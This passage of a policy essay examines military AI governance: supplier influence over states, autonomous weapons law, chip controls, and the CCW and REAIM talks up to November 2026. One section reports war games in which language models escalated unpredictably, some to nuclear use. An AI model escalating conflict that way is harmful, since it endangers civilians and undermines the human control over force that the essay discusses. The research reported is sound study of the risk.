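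Militaries also depend on companies that do not build mainly for war. Scharre said the Pentagon paid for 36% of the world's research and development in 1960, but only 3% in 2024. It used to steer technology, and now has to buy much of it from firms that sell to everyone. Kaspersen worried that these firms do not have to show their products are safe for military use, and that armed forces may buy them with less scrutiny than in the past. Payne thought countries importing such systems would be in a still weaker position. Like drivers who lease a car and never open the bonnet, he said, they would depend on the supplier for every upgrade and might not understand what they had.

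These worries have held up well. In 2024 Scharre gave the example of Starlink, the satellite internet service, whose owner gained influence over the war in Ukraine by controlling infrastructure there. In the Iran war the US military relied on software from Palantir and, reportedly, Anthropic. The same year, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over limits on the military's use of the company's models. A supplier that can set such limits has some power over how a state fights. That power may restrain a government or endanger its troops, depending on the limit and the supplier.

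### Lawful weapons and unlawful use

When Kaspersen asked about the claim that precise AI weapons can comply with the law, Scharre told the Carnegie Council that states could quite clearly use autonomous weapons lawfully. He said the important question was whether they would. That depends partly on the weapon, since some are harder to use lawfully than others. Landmines, for example, can kill civilians decades after a war. It also depends on how much a government wants to avoid civilian deaths, which Scharre thought varied widely.

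Even a government that wants to show restraint may change its mind. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused much anxiety after the First World War. But within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States declared unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, though its submarines were no different from the day before. Scharre saw a possible parallel in reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, though he noted that the Israeli military denied them.

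This is a serious objection to relying on peacetime promises about AI, because testing whether a weapon can distinguish a tank from a bus doesn't show what a frightened government will order it to attack.

### Language models

In June 2024, Roff saw little use for language models in military operations, because they make things up. She would accept them for writing memos, if someone checked the result, or for psychological operations. She also feared that companies would promise too much to officials who lacked the technical knowledge to question them.

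If Maven did run Claude in Iran, her doubts about usefulness were out of date within two years. Her concern about errors is still reasonable, since a military can adopt a tool widely before it knows how often the tool is wrong.

Payne's view that AI is brilliant at tactics but poor at strategy is harder to judge. He thought machines would struggle to work out what an opponent wants and how hard it will fight. In 2024 Stanford HAI published the results of a war game in which five language models played the countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

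Payne later ran games with language models himself. One explanation for the models' escalation is that the text they learn from contains much more reasoning about how to escalate than about how to calm a crisis. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that they may instead escalate because of the objectives the game gives them. Its researchers gave the models no specified goals and let them describe their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose moves from a menu. The researchers ran only three cases a few times each, so they could not tell which explanation was right or which of the two changes had mattered.

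## What can arms control teach AI governance?

Classical arms control limits things that outsiders can count or inspect, such as missiles, warheads and enriched uranium. Payne and Roff doubted that this approach could work for AI. Scharre agreed that a ban on AI or autonomy was impractical, but he thought governments could reuse some tools of the nuclear age. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without starting to negotiate a treaty.

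### Definitions and cheating

Payne told the Carnegie Council that "AI" is a marketing term for a wide range of technologies, so a treaty would have to specify which ones it covers and in which parts of warfare. Even a rule against algorithms making life-and-death decisions would be hard to apply. The pilot of an F-35 fighter pulls the trigger, but software on the aircraft, some of it using machine learning, combines the information the pilot uses to decide what to attack. In Payne's view, AI is already part of that decision.

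He also thought cheating would be easy. Building a nuclear weapon in secret takes a lot of infrastructure, but a government is only "one upload away" from making a human-controlled weapon autonomous, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Governments also have a strong reason to cheat if AI adds as much to fighting power as Payne expected.

Diplomats have since made some progress on the definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The version the group adopted in September 2026 excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific targets and the timing. It would exclude an F-35 whose pilot chooses the target, and probably Israel's Gospel.

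Payne's point about cheating is harder to answer. An inspector can't tell by looking at the outside of a drone which software it will run in a war, and the CCW has no inspectors.

### Roff's example from 1944

Roff told the Carnegie Council that a ban on machines that select and attack targets would catch defences that militaries have used for decades. Her example is the Allied defence against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at Britain in 1944:

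1. Radar tracked the incoming V-1.
2. A computer used its course, speed and height to calculate where a shell could meet it.
3. An anti-aircraft gun fired a 90-mm shell towards that point.
4. A proximity fuse set off the shell when it came close, so the gunners needed neither a direct hit nor a preset timer.

According to Roff, people only switched on the radar and computer and loaded the shell. She argued that a ban on such technology would outlaw all missile defence, including Iron Dome, and could affect anti-ship and cruise missiles. She said no state would agree to such a ban.

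Roff's wartime example is weaker than she suggested. Operators of the American SCR-584 radar, which the Allies used against the V-1, found a target before switching to automatic tracking, so a person still selected it. But some modern defences can select targets themselves, and Roff is surely right that governments which depend on them will not give them up.

### Banning a use instead of a technology

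A treaty can ban one use of a technology and allow others. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the protocol is regarded as a case of banning a weapon before anyone used it, and 111 states had joined by May 2026. They include China, Russia and the United States.

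The ICRC wants a similar approach to autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people and those that behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. Missile defences that fire only at incoming rockets could still be allowed. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a weapon that attacks tanks, since tanks have crews.

Playing devil's advocate, Roff asked why a machine should not target people. If the problem is that software cannot tell fighters from civilians, better data might one day solve it. If the objection is moral, it needs some grounding, possibly in the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" in cases treaties do not cover. She did not expect states to accept a ban based on the clause. But states can agree to a new rule without deriving it from an old one, as they did when they banned blinding lasers.

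Roff's practical objection is more serious. She asked what purpose a ban would serve if the states that sign it neither have the weapons nor expect to get them, and compared it to the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The laser protocol does not settle her question, because blinding lasers offered little military advantage, while a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link offers a lot.

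Roff preferred to ask how far away human oversight can be, in distance and time, and how much the situation may change before a weapon strikes. The expert group eventually took a similar approach. Its September 2026 text calls for suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It also calls for people to be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

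### Using the law that already exists

Roff also asked why weapons reviews and the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons were not enough. In her book, Leins examines how existing international law applies to nanomaterials. The same method suits AI because lawyers can ask what a weapon does without first agreeing on what counts as AI.

Weapons reviews also offer a partial answer to Payne's worry about uploads. Under ICRC guidance, states should review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that changes its function, so an update that lets a supervised drone choose its own targets should lead to a new review. But because states review their own weapons, a review can help a government that wants to obey the law while giving its rivals little reason to believe that it does.

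### What Scharre would borrow

Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the comparison with nuclear weapons was contentious but useful. Governments had slowed the spread of those weapons, though not perfectly, while making civilian nuclear energy more widely available. They did this through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency and further safeguards, and by controlling the key ingredients, weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

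Scharre thought advanced chips could play a similar role for AI. In 2024, he said, the most capable models needed tens of thousands of these chips. One company in Taiwan made them, using technology from only three countries: Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Controls on the chips would leave 99% of AI applications unaffected, which he considered almost the best part of the idea.

Chip controls would do little about most of the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva, because software that recognises a tank can run on a modest chip inside a drone. They might slow work on the large models that help staff find targets. Scharre was more worried about the safety of the most capable AI systems than about autonomous weapons. He wanted independent experts to test those systems, and eventually something like the shared safety standards of commercial aviation.

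Chip controls also lack the bargain behind nuclear safeguards. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. The American controls on chip exports to China, which Scharre cited as proof that control is possible, offer China nothing comparable.

Scharre's other nuclear example was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. He said the United States shared this technology with its competitors because it did not want a rogue Soviet commander to use a bomb. He suggested looking for AI methods that likewise improve safety without adding to a rival's power.

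Safety improvements in targeting software are difficult to share. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more destructive, but software that better distinguishes soldiers from civilians makes a drone deadlier to soldiers as well as safer for civilians. Methods for testing a system, or for calling off an attack after launch, would be easier to share.

### Talking to rivals

Scharre also recommended confidence-building measures, which fall short of formal arms control but can still limit competition. He had taken part in "track-two" talks, which bring together experts instead of governments, with people from competitor nations. He said little about the talks because they depend on privacy, but he had found them candid and constructive. He said a clearer understanding of the disagreement is very valuable even if nobody changes position.

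Roff also thought confidence-building measures were probably the best option, but she expected them among allies and other like-minded states, which could share information and make sure that their systems do not attack each other's forces. Such measures are easier to arrange but do less to prevent a war. In Laird's Kaliningrad scenario, for example, an agreement within NATO would not stop Russia from misreading the drone attacks.

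Rivals can sometimes agree on narrow commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily check the other's compliance, but a leader who wants to keep that decision anyway gives up little by making the promise.

Kaspersen told Scharre that weapons treaties had taken roughly eight to sixteen years, and that there was not that much time with AI. She also said that regular dialogue with scientists ended when technological development moved from the defence industry to commercial companies. Scientists then had to find a new role in the talks, while diplomats' technical understanding declined.

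### The 2023 governance proposals

The initiative's framework of July 2023 tried to fill some of these gaps. It asked for:

- a neutral technical organisation to assess which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance;
- a governance body with limited powers to enforce global standards;
- a set of tools with which organisations could assess and certify their compliance;
- technology for auditing AI systems and reducing their risks;
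- a Global AI Observatory to improve understanding between scientists and policymakers.

That October, Kaspersen's article on "middleware" emphasized connecting existing efforts. Similarly, she told Scharre that AI is not a monolith and that a monolithic response would not work. He agreed that different contexts need different frameworks.

The framework shares with arms control the idea that promises need some outside check. But it is a plan for AI in general, and certification is better suited to a company that wants customers' trust than to an army that keeps its software secret. Another difficulty, according to Roff, was that the standards that organisations had adopted for responsible AI covered processes, such as whether a company has a procedure for managing data, rather than technical requirements. A certificate based on them would not show that a weapon can recognise a target.

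The UN General Assembly has since created something like the observatory, an international scientific panel on AI set up in 2025, but limited it to non-military uses. That leaves military AI to other forums, above all the CCW.

### The Geneva talks, 2014 to 2026

CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then created a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Gill chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, when it agreed on guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. States endorsed the principles in 2019, with one addition. This showed that consensus was possible on general statements, but the principles did not ban anything.

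In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the work. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its elements by consensus on September 4, 2026. The ICRC complained that states had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on any prohibitions or restrictions. It said the final text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for one. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and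 China abstained.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16 with several proposals before its 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining questions through negotiations, not another round of discussion. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described a slower plan from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's committees.

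The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could put one into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military operations change. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if militaries use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had not announced a position but had resisted binding rules before, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The same report said that Russia, the United States and Israel consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. The ICRC replied that this law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

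| Proposal or decision | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

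### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is about three-quarters of the membership, but any one state could still block a decision.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for legal rules, gave a detailed account of the last night. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions, and their "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to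 accept any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Much of this happened behind closed doors. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document records that states failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not identify the states that objected. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also describes a softened result, and attributes to activists the charge that Russia and the United States blocked stronger language.

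Under the adopted text, the expert group must write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it is to recommend, also by consensus, what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

Stop Killer Robots called the conference's outcome a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both views have some merit. The group previously had to list elements of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument itself. Løvold's claim that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is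 a little too strong, since Washington had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result. But both countries kept their veto, and the commitment to prohibitions disappeared.

By 2028 the process will be fourteen years old, close to the top of Kaspersen's range, and it may still not have produced a treaty. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s. Leaving the CCW would remove the veto, but Russia and the United States could stay out of the new negotiations, which is Roff's objection.

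### REAIM

REAIM avoids the veto by asking governments to endorse non-binding documents. It also covers military AI in general, so it can address systems such as Gospel and Maven. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its first call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

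The first summit's call to action said that people should remain responsible and accountable when they use military AI, relying on much the same assurance that Wallach had challenged in his keynote. Three years later, the two countries whose rivalry worried him most would not sign even a voluntary declaration.
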